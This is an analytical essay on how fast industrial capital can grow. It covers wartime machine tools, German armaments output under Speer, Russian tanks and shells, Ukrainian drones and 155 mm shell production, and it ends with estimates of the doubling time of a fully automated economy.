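| 1945 | 48,170 | 200 | 0.4% |

American toolmakers may have kept a larger share of their machines in 1940, when they were adding floor space and weapons plants had only begun to order. But by 1942 British toolmakers were supplying at least nine of every ten machines they made to other users, and American toolmakers were under similar pressure from weapons plants.

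The Senate committee counted about 300 machine tool companies in 1952, with an average investment of about $800,000, or about $240 million in all. Their normal sales were $300 million a year, so they sold machines worth as much as their own capital in under ten months. By a rough calculation that ignores wear, if they had kept a tenth of those machines for their own use, their capital would have grown by 12.5 percent a year and doubled in about six years. Machine tool output grew several times faster than that during the war.

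The ten-month figure is too short to be a doubling time for self-reproduction. Sales include the value of steel and parts that toolmakers bought, and the investment figure presumably reflects what the companies had paid for old plant before prices rose steeply. A toolmaker also could not reproduce itself using only its own products, since a factory needs a building, cranes and wiring too.

### Why output fell first

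Machine tool deliveries had reached $100 million a month by Pearl Harbor. The War Production Board asked for $166 million a month in 1942, but toolmakers averaged about $128 million, their highest for any year. Munitions output peaked about a year later, in late 1943 and early 1944.

Machine tools last for decades, so demand for them depends more on how fast weapons plants are growing than on how much they produce. Suppose a country's weapons plants have 100,000 machines and replace 5 percent of them a year. To add 50,000 in a year, they need 55,000 new machines. If the plants then stop expanding, they need only 7,500 replacements the next year. Orders for tools fall by 86 percent, but weapons output stays level and can even keep rising as crews learn to use the new machines.

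American Machinist's *Machining for freedom* dates the last big government order for the aviation industry to November 1942, when many aircraft plants were still far from full production. The backlog kept toolmakers busy for some months. So their output fell because the country had nearly enough tools for the weapons it planned to make, and the 1942 peak doesn't show how fast machine tools could have multiplied if the aim had been to keep adding more.

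The toolmakers' caution about new buildings turned out to be justified. After the war the government sold 300,000 surplus machines, equal to a fifth of the 1945 stock, at 15 cents on the dollar, and machine tool production slumped for five years.

### The German comparison

The postwar United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that German metalworking had more machines per worker than American metalworking, and attributed this to the hoarding of old-fashioned, general-purpose tools. Ristuccia and Tooze tested this explanation with machine counts from both countries. The German data came from official surveys in 1935 and 1938, covering 174 types of tool in 27 branches of metalworking. They extended these data with sales figures and later estimates. The American data came from five large sample surveys that the magazine American Machinist ran between 1925 and 1945. For the 1935 survey, the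 magazine used 10,000 questionnaires and scaled up the replies by the number of workers in each industry.

Germany and the United States used the same types of machines in different proportions. In 1930 German plants had as many lathes per worker as American plants but fewer than half as many production grinders. They had about as many turret lathes. A skilled worker sets up a series of cutting tools on a turret lathe, and an unskilled worker can then bring them into place with levers. German plants were short of fully automatic lathes and of centreless grinders, which finish round parts without clamping them and were typical of Detroit engine plants.

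By 1938 Germany had closed much of the gap with the United States, and by 1945 it had 47 percent more machine tools per worker. Most of the increase came from new purchases, many of them mass-production machines, which contradicts the Bombing Survey's account. But German firms also kept buying simple engine lathes, and ended the war with almost three times as many per worker as American firms, which bought more selectively. Between 1930 and 1945 the German stock grew fast enough to double in 13 years, compared with 28 years for the American stock, which had shrunk in the Depression.

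Ristuccia and Tooze split output growth from 1929 to 1944 into contributions from capital, weighted 0.3, and labour, weighted 0.7, and attribute the rest to productivity. They add up percentage changes, which works well for small changes but overstates productivity's contribution when output triples. The last three rows repeat the calculation with logarithms.

| Metalworking, 1929–44 | Germany | United States |
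|---|---|---|
| Rise in output | 225% | 282% |
| Rise in number of machine tools | 125% | 36% |
| Rise in employment | 122% | 133% |
| Published shares: capital, labour, productivity | 17%, 38%, 45% | 4%, 33%, 63% |
| Capital's share, in logarithms | 21% | 7% |
| Labour's share, in logarithms | 47% | 44% |
| Productivity's share, in logarithms | 32% | 49% |

Capital was the smallest source of growth in both countries, but its share was more than four times as large in Germany as in the United States by the published figures, and three times as large when calculated in logarithms. The study's separate breakdown for 1939 to 1944 repeats the 282 percent rise in American output, apparently by mistake, since its own index rises by 360 percent over those years. If the breakdown is recalculated in logarithms with the 360 percent rise, capital accounts for 9 percent of American growth, labour for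 44 percent and productivity for 47 percent.

The productivity share also reflects longer running hours and new buildings, because the calculation counts only workers and machines. Field, by contrast, found that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. Ristuccia and Tooze attribute the difference mainly to his broader coverage and to his comparing 1941 with 1948, which leaves out the wartime peak.

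### What toolmakers had to bring in

Even an industry that kept all the machines it made would have needed steel, iron castings, copper and aluminium from mines, mills and foundries. In late 1951 American toolmakers had been allotted metal but had trouble getting mills to accept their orders until the government gave them the same priority as military programmes. Toolmakers also needed electric power and motors. The main motor and starter for one of the Fisher-built lathes cost $946, about 1 percent of the lathe's price, but the lathe could not run without them.

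Skilled workers took longest to replace. Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of the year, too many for the experienced workers to train. Its efficiency fell from 90 to 57 on the company's scale. If all the recruits went into production, the company had about 2.7 times as many production workers but only about 1.7 times as much output.

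## Stocks, earlier investment and imports: Germany from 1942, Russia and Ukraine from 2022

The United States built most of its war plants and used them within about five years, so the same statistics cover both the investment and the weapons. In Germany from 1942, and in Russia and Ukraine from 2022, the extra weapons relied heavily on earlier investment, old stocks or imports. German aircraft firms had enlarged their plants years before output peaked. Russia refurbished tanks that Soviet factories had built decades earlier, and Ukraine assembled drones from Chinese parts. Growth rates for these surges leave out the earlier years and foreign factories that made them possible.

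### The German armaments index

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of armaments output, set at 100 for the start of that year, reached 230 in February 1944 and peaked at 330 that July, despite increasingly heavy bombing. These figures come from *Disintegration*, a chapter of Adam Tooze's history *The Wages of Destruction*. Output doubled every 17 months on average, but growth was uneven, with the index rising by about three-quarters in 1942, about a quarter in 1943 and more than 40 percent in the five months to July 1944.

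The older account credits Speer's reorganisation. He cut the number of weapon types so that firms could make longer runs of each, limited design changes, dropped polishing and other finishing work, and made firms share their methods in committees. In May 1942 the government ordered a general move to fixed-price contracts. Under the earlier cost-plus contracts, a firm received its costs plus a percentage, so it earned more by spending more. The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the "single great success" of the German war economy.

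Historians have often supported this account with a table by the statistician Rolf Wagenführ, which overstates productivity because it leaves out capital. In his figures, armaments output triples by the summer of 1944 with only 30 percent more workers, so output per worker rises 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that would attribute about three-quarters of the growth to productivity.

The index also makes Speer's record look better than it was. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) point out in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* that his officials deliberately chose two months of low output as the base and left out the large increase between 1938 and 1940. The officials also counted weapons made in occupied countries, including Poland, where output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. They even counted older equipment that workshops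 had only repaired, which takes much less work than building it.

Two of these historians, Scherner and Streb, later studied the armaments industry as a whole. In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (2016), they revise the output and productivity series and find no break in 1942. The unusual year is 1941, when domestic output and productivity both fell. They suggest that firms temporarily disrupted production by passing work to subcontractors and installing more equipment per worker. Speer therefore took office just after a slump, when some of the investment that had contributed to it had not yet raised output.

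### German plant and practice from before 1942

Germany began to build this capacity well before the war. Using revised investment figures, Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, dates the start of an investment boom aimed mainly at war industry to 1936 or 1937. Scherner (2012), in *‘Armament in depth’ or ‘armament in breadth’?*, reports that weapons spending stagnated between 1937 and 1939 while investment in munitions plants grew considerably. A country that spends this way has fewer weapons at first but can make more later. German metalworking also had a large and growing stock of machine tools.

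The most detailed evidence comes from aircraft firms, which made about 40 percent of German armaments by value. Budraß and his colleagues used a state-owned auditing company's reports on six firms and the files of a seventh. These seven firms made up about half of the industry. Their published accounts understate their capital because the government let them write off new plant unusually fast and because they leased some plants from the state or other firms. The three historians therefore added back the extra write-offs and, where they had figures, the leased plants.

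| Average growth per year, seven aircraft firms | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, adjusted | 18.3% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| Production workers | 24.5% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

Capital would double in about four years at the rate before 1941, and in nearly nine at the later rate. The years covered differ from firm to firm, but the firms clearly did much of their expanding before Speer arrived.

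Their productivity followed the same pattern. Value added per production worker (the value of output minus purchased materials and parts) grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941. Growth then slowed to 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943. In total, value added per worker rose by 59 percent over the four years before Speer's term and 7 percent over his first two, whereas Wagenführ's table shows output per worker in all armaments rising by 89 percent over those two years.

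Much of the early gain came from practice with one aircraft, the Ju 88 bomber. In 1938 the aviation ministry told several firms to give up their own models and make the Ju 88 or parts of it. Three of them needed an average of 100,000 working hours per aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. Junkers, the lead firm, needed about 7,000 by the autumn of 1943. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the fall came before Speer took office. The share is probably higher, because the 1943 figure leaves out the two less experienced firms.

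Individual workers can't have done most of the learning, because too few of them stayed. At the end of each accounting year from 1939 to 1942, Junkers had hired about 40 percent of its employees during that year. Budraß and his colleagues think managers learned how to organise production so that newcomers could do it. The aircraft maker Siebel needed 9 workers for final assembly of one Ju 88 in 1941, but only 2.2 in 1943, after it introduced assembly lines. Changing the product could undo such gains. Heinkel's Oranienburg plant was the most productive of the seven in 1940, but its output per worker fell after the government switched it from one bomber to the wings of another and then to a third aircraft.

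Two of Speer's supposed innovations also predated him in this industry. The aviation ministry had paid fixed prices for aircraft since 1937, and the Ju 88 firms had shared technical knowledge before his committees existed. The ministry kept control of aircraft production until early 1944, although Speer set the wider framework. The published version of the study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009), also concludes that growth was much more continuous than it appears in the index.

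The growth shown in these firm accounts explains only part of the rise in the index. If the firms' workforce grew by 9.7 percent a year after 1941 and value added per worker by about 3.6 percent, their total value added rose by roughly 29 percent in two years. The armaments index more than doubled over the same period, and its aircraft component moved much like the total. Aircraft prices were falling, so value added understates the growth in aircraft output. The rest of the gap presumably reflects purchased parts, repairs, faster growth at other firms and the low base.

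### Work in progress and forced labour

The 1944 surge in German aircraft production is the clearest example of output that someone else had prepared. In late February, American bombers attacked all the major German aircraft factories. The aviation ministry then agreed to share control of production with Speer's officials through a new body, the Fighter Staff. Monthly aircraft output rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 in September, and the airframe weight produced doubled between February and July. Speer's officials said they had revolutionised the industry.

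But even the simplest fighter took six months to make from raw material. The Fighter Staff's measures in February could not have had their full effect before August, a month after the index peaked. Many of the aircraft completed that spring must already have been in the factories as metal and half-finished parts. The aviation ministry had also obtained 560,000 more workers during 1943 and begun to expand engine production. These claims come from a report that the ministry wrote to dispute Speer's, so it had an interest in stressing them, but the six-month production time supports its account.

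Speer himself gave journalists another explanation in June 1944, saying that his ministry had brought in capacity from the tank and armour industries. Tooze adds that the Fighter Staff could give aircraft makers an unprecedented amount of material, labour, food and transport. A 72-hour week became normal across the aircraft plants. The aircraft industry was thus drawing on converted capacity, outside inputs and longer hours.

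Forced labour was one of the main sources of additional workers. At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, German production workers fell from 7,073 in March 1942 to 3,656 two years later, but the total rose from 9,347 to 11,706 because the firm used 6,240 concentration camp prisoners. No other firm in the group depended on prisoners to that extent. At Junkers in September 1943, more than a third of employees were foreign civilians, many of whom had not come freely, and about 2 percent were prisoners of war or camp prisoners.

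Other camp labour doesn't appear in the factories' own employment figures. By one estimate, SS subcontractors using prisoners made 35 percent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg plant in the summer of 1944. Two camps, Flossenbürg and Mauthausen, supplied the plant. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg and its subcamps, and many thousands more died at Mauthausen. An index that divides German output by German employment counts these prisoners' work as German productivity.

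Occupied countries supplied goods as well as people. The aircraft maker Arado received components and finished aircraft from firms in Denmark, France and the Sudetenland, and French firms built transport aircraft for Junkers. Germany also relied on iron and metal ores from Ukraine until the Red Army took the last of the mines in February 1944.

The evidence therefore supports only a fairly small part of Speer's claim. Output did grow, even allowing for the faults of the index, and the ministry could move resources quickly to whichever weapon had priority. Rationalisation also continued after 1941, as the falling labour hours for the Ju 88 show, but firms had begun it years earlier. The case for Speer is probably stronger for weapons whose makers were still on cost-plus contracts in 1942. Budraß and his colleagues warned that aircraft might be an exception. Scherner and Streb's finding for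 the whole industry makes that less likely, although a smooth total could still hide a change in a smaller branch such as tanks.

### Russian tanks, new and refurbished

A refurbished tank is a more extreme case of earlier investment, because most of the tank already exists. Workers strip an old tank, repair the hull, engine and gun, and add modern sights, radios and armour. This takes far less plant than making a hull, turret and engine from steel.

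In February 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that Russian industry was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year to the army. About 80 percent of the armoured vehicles delivered came from storage. If that share held for tanks, Russia was refurbishing about 1,200 a year and building about 300. The institute expected vehicles to need more extensive repairs during 2025 and most of the usable stock to be gone by 2026.

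Analysts can check the refurbishment figure by counting tanks in satellite images of the storage bases. Lrytas' *Analitiko kirtis Maskvai* (2026) reports a count from June 2026 by an analyst known as Jompy, who found 2,088 tanks at nine sites. They included T-54s and T-55s, designs from the 1940s and 1950s, and Jompy thinks far fewer than 2,088 are of real use. Similar counts put the stock before the 2022 invasion at a little over 7,000. About 5,000 tanks therefore left storage in a little over four years, or more than 1,100 a year, which is close to the institute's estimate. Some of them were probably stripped for spare parts, and images can't show tanks under a roof.

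Russia needed that many because its losses were so large. According to tportal's *Rusi grade novu tenkovsku silu* (2026), they passed 3,000 tanks during 2024, roughly the number in active service before the invasion.

A refurbishment rate measures how fast workshops can repair tanks, which indicates very little about how fast factories can build them. If Russia delivers 1,500 tanks a year and 1,200 come from storage, deliveries fall by 80 percent when storage is empty, even though factories can still build as many tanks as before. To make up the difference, factories would need to build five times as many new tanks, which would take more than two years even if new production doubled every year. In practice the decline starts earlier and is more gradual, because crews take the best tanks first and the remaining ones need more work. Workshops can also keep repairing tanks damaged at the front.

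In 2026 some of the bases began to fill again. Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Stockpiles With New and Refurbished Armored Vehicles and Artillery* (2026) cites Jompy's reports of new T-90M tanks, troop carriers and infantry fighting vehicles at one base and new self-propelled guns at another. Refurbished T-72s at a third base may have come from factories or from other depots. Axe's *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles* (2026) reports that in December Mark Krutov of Radio Free Europe compared images of that third base with images from September 2025 and saw up to 300 new tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

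Axe attributes the increase to Russia holding most of its vehicles back from the fighting in Ukraine while raising production. Part of the change at the bases may therefore come from lower losses. An increase of up to 300 vehicles over more than a year also isn't enough to calculate the production rate, because active units receive new vehicles too. But it suggests that Russia is no longer using all of its new production to replace losses.

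### Russian shells

Russia has drawn shells from new production, old stocks and imports at the same time. The same institute reported in early 2024 that Russian industry expected to make 1.3 million 152 mm shells that year, up from about a million in 2023, and 800,000 smaller 122 mm shells. It estimated that Russia also had about three million old shells in stock, many of them in poor condition.

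North Korea was the third source. Researchers at the Open Source Centre, a British group, worked with Reuters to track four Russian ships by satellite. They counted 64 voyages from North Korea between September 2023 and March 2025, carrying almost 16,000 containers, and estimated that these held four to six million shells. In July 2025, South Korean military intelligence gave a higher figure of 28,000 containers, enough for 12 million 152 mm shells. Its figures imply about 430 shells per container, compared with 250 to 375 for the ship-tracking estimate. Nobody outside the Russian and North Korean governments knows how many containers held other cargo.

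Even the lower estimate comes to about 2.5 million shells a year, more than the 2.1 million howitzer shells that Russian industry expected to make in 2024. Anyone who inferred Russian factory output from shell fire could therefore have overestimated it by a factor of two or more. In October 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official said that North Korea's shipments had fallen by more than half that year because its own stock was running low.

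Russian factories have meanwhile expanded a great deal. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Nearly Empty Military Depots Are Filling Up Again* refers to major increases in ammunition production for 2025. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated in early 2026 that Russia had made about seven million rounds in 2025, compared with 400,000 in 2021, which implies that output doubled about once a year. The total includes mortar bombs, tank rounds and rockets as well as howitzer shells, so it isn't comparable with the figures cited earlier. If the estimate is roughly right, new production has grown fast enough to replace much of the ammunition that the depots and North Korea used to supply. New tanks have not replaced those from the depots on anything like the same scale.

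### Ukrainian drones and their parts

Ukraine's drone industry grew faster than any of these. The figures below come from Ukrainian officials, without an independent count to check them against, and do not always cover the same types of drone.

| Year | Drones | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | a few thousand | rough estimate |
| 2023 | about 300,000 | output of all types |
| 2024 | about 2.2 million | output of all types |
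| 2025 | about 4.5 million | planned state purchases of first-person-view drones |

Ukrainian output rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, doubling every four months. The 2025 plan called for about twice the 2024 output. Epoch AI's growth rate for the war is much lower, but it covers worldwide output. The difference between the two rates suggests how much of the Ukrainian surge came from moving work and parts from elsewhere.

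A small first-person-view drone consists of a frame, four motors with their controllers, a flight computer, a camera, a radio link and a battery. Chinese factories already made these parts in large numbers for hobbyists and makers of camera drones. Ukrainian firms bought them, added their own software, radios and warheads, and assembled the drones, often in small workshops with soldering irons and 3D printers. A workshop like that can open within weeks. But four million drones need 16 million motors, and a workshop can't make motors without winding machines, magnets and bearings.

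China has been the main supplier throughout, but the imported share depends on what one counts. A count of finished parts treats a motor wound in Ukraine as local, even if its magnets and wire are imported. In March 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy delivered a batch of 1,000 drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. The batch made news in a year when the government planned to buy 4.5 million drones, which suggests that other makers still depended heavily on imports. Even Ukrainian-made circuit boards generally use foreign chips.

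Ukraine's drone industry had high output growth and low closure, as the opening section defines those terms. Like American synthetic rubber, it could grow quickly because it needed only part of what older industries already made. It also depended on Chinese policy. China has tightened export controls on drones and their parts since 2023, and Ukrainian firms have had to buy through intermediaries or find other suppliers.

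### Restarting 155 mm shell production

The 155 mm shell is the standard heavy artillery round of NATO armies. After the Cold War, production in the United States and Europe shrank to what peacetime training and small wars required. When demand rose in 2022, governments had old plants, trained crews and a proven design. The U.S. Army's shell-body plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, occupies a former locomotive repair works that the Army took over in the early 1950s.

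| Shells per month | Early 2022 | Reached | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 14,000 | about 40,000 in early 2025 | 100,000 by October 2025 |
| European Union, capacity | about 25,000 | about 83,000 in January 2024 | about 167,000 by the end of 2025 |

The American figures come from the Army. Output nearly tripled in three years, doubling about every two years, while the goal would have required it to double every 15 or 16 months. The European figures are converted from the European Commission's annual numbers, which measure production capacity rather than output. In a July 2024 investigation, Radio Free Europe and other news organisations quoted a senior industry source who put real capacity at about 580,000 shells a year, or 48,000 a month.

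The first increases came mostly from extra shifts and new equipment in existing plants, but the larger goals required new plants. Making a shell involves forging and machining a steel body, filling it with explosive, and supplying a fuze and a propelling charge, so the slowest stage limits the number of complete rounds. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to make 30,000 bodies a month, nearly a third of the American goal. According to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general reported in July 2026, two years after the plant's completion, that it had not produced any. The Army had spent $469 million on it. Peck (2026) writes in *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* that such problems were disrupting the Army's plans to increase production.

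The Texas plant suggests that factories still take a long time to build, even for a simple product that armies have used for generations. In August 2025 the Army awarded a $635 million contract for another artillery complex, this one at its ammunition plant in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). That was three and a half years after the invasion, and the contractor still had to design it.

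Slow construction is partly a choice, since the United States was not mobilising its economy and could have spent far more. Firms are also reluctant, as American toolmakers were in 1940, to build plants that may stand idle when a war ends. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces require (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Without such a plan, manufacturers have little basis for judging how many shells the government will still be buying when a new plant is ready.

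## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Wartime factories always relied on things they had not made, such as lathes from older industries, newly hired workers, stored Soviet tanks or Chinese motors. A fully automated economy with no trading partners would have to make all its new capital with the capital it already had. No such economy exists, but statistical agencies record what each industry buys and what equipment it uses, which is enough to estimate roughly how fast one could grow. With present American production methods, productive capital would double in about a year if all output went into growth, and in about two years if people consumed a good part of it.

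### From a ratio to a doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar make the simplest estimate in *The industrial explosion*, dividing the value of the capital in American manufacturing by the value manufacturers add in a year. The result is about two years, which they adjust to about one. (They print the sums in billions of dollars instead of trillions, but the ratio is the same.) Longer running hours alone could justify an adjustment of that size, since manufacturers' answers to the Census Bureau in 2005 implied that they could make 1.9 times as much in an emergency.

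Manufacturers would need two years to make capital worth as much as they already have. If every new machine stood idle until the whole set was complete, the capital stock would double in those two years. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, it would help make the rest, and the stock would double in 0.69 times as long (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or 1.4 years. If manufacturers needed only one year to make that much capital, the stock would double in a little over eight months. Wear lengthens both doubling times. If 7 percent of the capital wore out each year, for example, the 1.4 years would become 1.6.

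The ratio also leaves out every industry except manufacturing, though a new factory needs builders, ore and electricity. Builders own little capital for the value they add, while mines and power companies own a great deal. Suppose a dollar's worth of new factory contains 60 cents of value added by manufacturers, who need $2 of capital for each dollar they add in a year. Builders add 20 cents and need 50 cents of capital per dollar, and mines and power companies add the other 20 cents and need $6. The whole chain needs $2.50 of capital for each dollar of factory it produces in a year, so the estimate rises from two years to two and a half. These numbers are invented, and real figures for the whole supply chain could instead give an estimate below two years.

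### Two industries that need each other

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and steel and needs no workers. Each machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year from a tonne of steel. Each machine in a steelworks makes a tonne of steel a year. One machine in ten wears out each year, and ore is free.

The whole economy takes longer to double its machines than the year or less that the workshops alone would suggest, because each workshop machine needs a steelworks machine to supply it. An economy with 200 machines, 100 in each industry, builds 100 a year and loses 20 to wear, for a net gain of 80, or 40 percent. Any other split gives slower growth. With 150 machines in workshops and 50 in steelworks, there is only enough steel for 50 new machines, and growth falls to 15 percent.

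Tracking where each product goes gives the same answer. Let m be the number of machines built in a year, s the tonnes of steel made that year, and g the growth rate. The economy has m + s machines in use.

Steel: s = m

Machines: m = 0.1 × (m + s) + g × (m + s)

Because s equals m, the second line becomes m = 2m × (0.1 + g), so g is 0.4. If growth is continuous, the stock doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.4, or 1.7 years. This g is the von Neumann growth rate of the two-industry economy, and the even split of machines between the industries is the mix that sustains it.

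With hundreds of industries, the principle is unchanged:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. A·x is the output that industries use up as materials, D·x replaces worn-out capital, and g·B·x is the extra capital they all need to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g for which some mix of positive outputs solves the equation. Household consumption doesn't appear because the calculation assumes there is none.

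### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, solves this equation for the United States. Binder takes A from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others. B and D come from official figures on each industry's equipment, structures and depreciation. He adds $7.1 trillion of highways, water systems and public power plants that private industry depends on, bringing total capital to about $34 trillion.

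| Assumption added at each step | Running hours | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | Current | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a cost | Current | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants are staffed round the clock | Wartime | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining takes twice as much capital | Wartime | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New capital takes time to enter use | Wartime | 0.59 | 14 months |
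| People consume part of the output | Wartime | 0.32 | 26 months |

The first row is based on free and unlimited labour, while the second includes the cost of the machines that would replace workers. A $30,000 robot body that works almost all the time does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the thinking of about 130. The estimate of 130 is much less certain because it relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which plausibly spans four orders of magnitude.

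In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and chips cuts the growth rate at current running hours from 0.56 to 0.33, and capital then takes 25 months to double. His later summary nevertheless says that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. His argument still holds at those costs, but the doubling time is about twice his headline figure of one year.

Round-the-clock staffing raises the growth rate because the same capital produces more. Binder takes the increase from the Census Bureau's emergency capacity figures, which still allow for maintenance. A wartime economy gets this gain only once, but an economy that reinvests its output permanently shortens its doubling time, because every new plant also runs day and night. If plants never stopped, the growth rate, including the cost of robots and computing, would be 1.26 per year, a doubling time of under seven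 months.

The next deduction comes from doubling the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, to allow for poorer deposits and a more expensive energy system. Binder then adds construction lags. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more growth it loses by waiting. In the economy of machines and steel, a half-year delay before each new machine starts work lowers growth from 40 percent to about 32 percent. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction, which is slower than the best Chinese projects and faster than most Western ones. If construction took two years, the growth rate would fall by roughly another tenth.

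The last row allows for consumption. Binder uses a standard formula in which people save more when returns are higher, but less if they care little about the future or if extra consumption matters much more to them when they are poor. His results match a discount rate of about 10 percent a year and a value of 1.5 for the preference about consumption when poor. The economy then invests a little over half of the output it could put into growth. No household or country saves nearly that large a share for expansion today, so the 26-month figure doesn't reflect present saving habits. Binder argues that competition would push saving up. If two countries start equal and could grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

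The mix of industries in this economy is very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the highest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries produce a tenth of output today and would produce more than three-fifths of it in Binder's economy. Robot factories would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. A country that doubled its robots every few months would therefore still have to double most of its capital. Reaching this mix from today's economy would take years, and until then the calculated rates don't apply.

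### Other countries and the value of old machines

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data that divide each economy into 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and Britain, where the data are unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The American rate is also 0.54 by this method, compared with 0.61 in the detailed calculation. Capital in these countries would double in 12 to 21 months, so the American result isn't peculiar to American industry. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he told a reader he would expect a somewhat higher rate there because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

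All of these estimates share a weakness in how they measure capital. Binder uses the value of equipment after depreciation. Suppose a plant cost $100 million to build, is now on the books at $55 million, and still makes as much as it did when new. Using the depreciated value, we would estimate that another plant of the same capacity costs $55 million. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all capital is less than a year old, so the true cost would be close to $100 million.

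The official figures avoid this error only if machines lose capacity as fast as they lose value. When machines lose capacity more slowly, as many do, the calculation overstates how fast the economy could grow. The calculation also subtracts more wear than young machines would suffer, which offsets part of the error. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio has the same problem if it uses depreciated capital.

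### Faster growth with older methods

The rates so far are for automated factories that copy the methods American firms used in 2017. Those firms paid high wages and low interest, so they bought durable, expensive machines to save labour. With cheap robots and capital that doubles every year, the best methods would be close to the reverse, with more robot labour and cheaper, less durable machines. In a later part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if producers changed their methods without inventing anything new. His central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

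He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With that change and the fastest demonstrated construction times, the rate reaches 0.88. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and a shift from specialised machines to more robot labour raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

The gain from cheaper equipment is among the least certain. Building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy will be a billion times larger by the time it wears out, but nobody knows how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of machine. The upper figure relies on component-by-component estimates by the AI model Claude, which are not based on measurements of actual designs.

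Binder also looked at American input-output tables from earlier decades and found that the maximum growth rate, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Technical progress mostly replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment was expensive to run when people did the work. If robots did it for a small fraction of the wage, the old mill would be the better design for rapid growth.

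The rate for 1947 depends on the assumed running hours. Binder assumes plants are staffed round the clock when he compares production methods across the decades, which gives a rate of 0.85 a year for 2017. If the 1947 rate was more than twice as high, it would exceed 1.7 a year, and capital would double in under five months. At 2017's actual hours, the 1947 rate would be above 1.2 a year, and capital would double in under seven months. Even the round-the-clock figure for 1947 is a guess, because Binder applies the output increases from the 2017 survey to every year.

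American business capital grew by only 16 percent between 1940 and 1944. If the finding is right, the methods of the 1940s could have doubled it within months, given unlimited labour and an economy devoted entirely to producing more capital. Actual growth was much slower because there were too few workers to staff new plants, and because the armed forces and civilians took most of what the existing plants made.

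Choosing the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 raises the rate further, to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year with most of the other changes included. But only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across any of those years. The more cautious version compares goods only in physical units, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and removes the costs of human presence. It gives a rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of a little over seven months.

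### Closure in small designs and large economies

Engineers had designed self-reproducing factories long before anyone did this calculation. In 1980 a NASA summer study sketched a factory that would mine lunar soil, make parts from it and assemble a copy of itself. It would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes and complete a copy in about a year. Since an unfinished copy would produce nothing, the doubling time would also be about a year.

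The designers thought the factory could reach a closure of 90 to 96 percent, with the rest, mainly electronics and precision parts, coming from Earth. The first copy would need only 4 to 10 tonnes of imports, but deliveries would have to double every year along with the number of factories. After ten doublings, the 1,024 factories would need roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of imports for their next copies.

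The engineer Carl Feynman calculated the doubling time of a machine shop that makes more machine shops. With human staff and ordinary equipment, he got about a year. Running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment shortened the doubling time, but the largest gain came from making everything a fifth of its normal size. Many industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink, partly because tools and parts have less far to travel. With all these changes, he got about five weeks. The tiny shops could later build full-sized ones.

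An ordinary machine shop buys its metal, electricity and electronics. A whole economy could double in five weeks only if the mills, power plants and chip factories also shrank and sped up. Feynman names ovens and electric motors among the things that don't speed up when shrunk, and making metal takes a lot of heat. His figure is better evidence that the metal-cutting part of an economy could multiply quickly than that an entire economy could.

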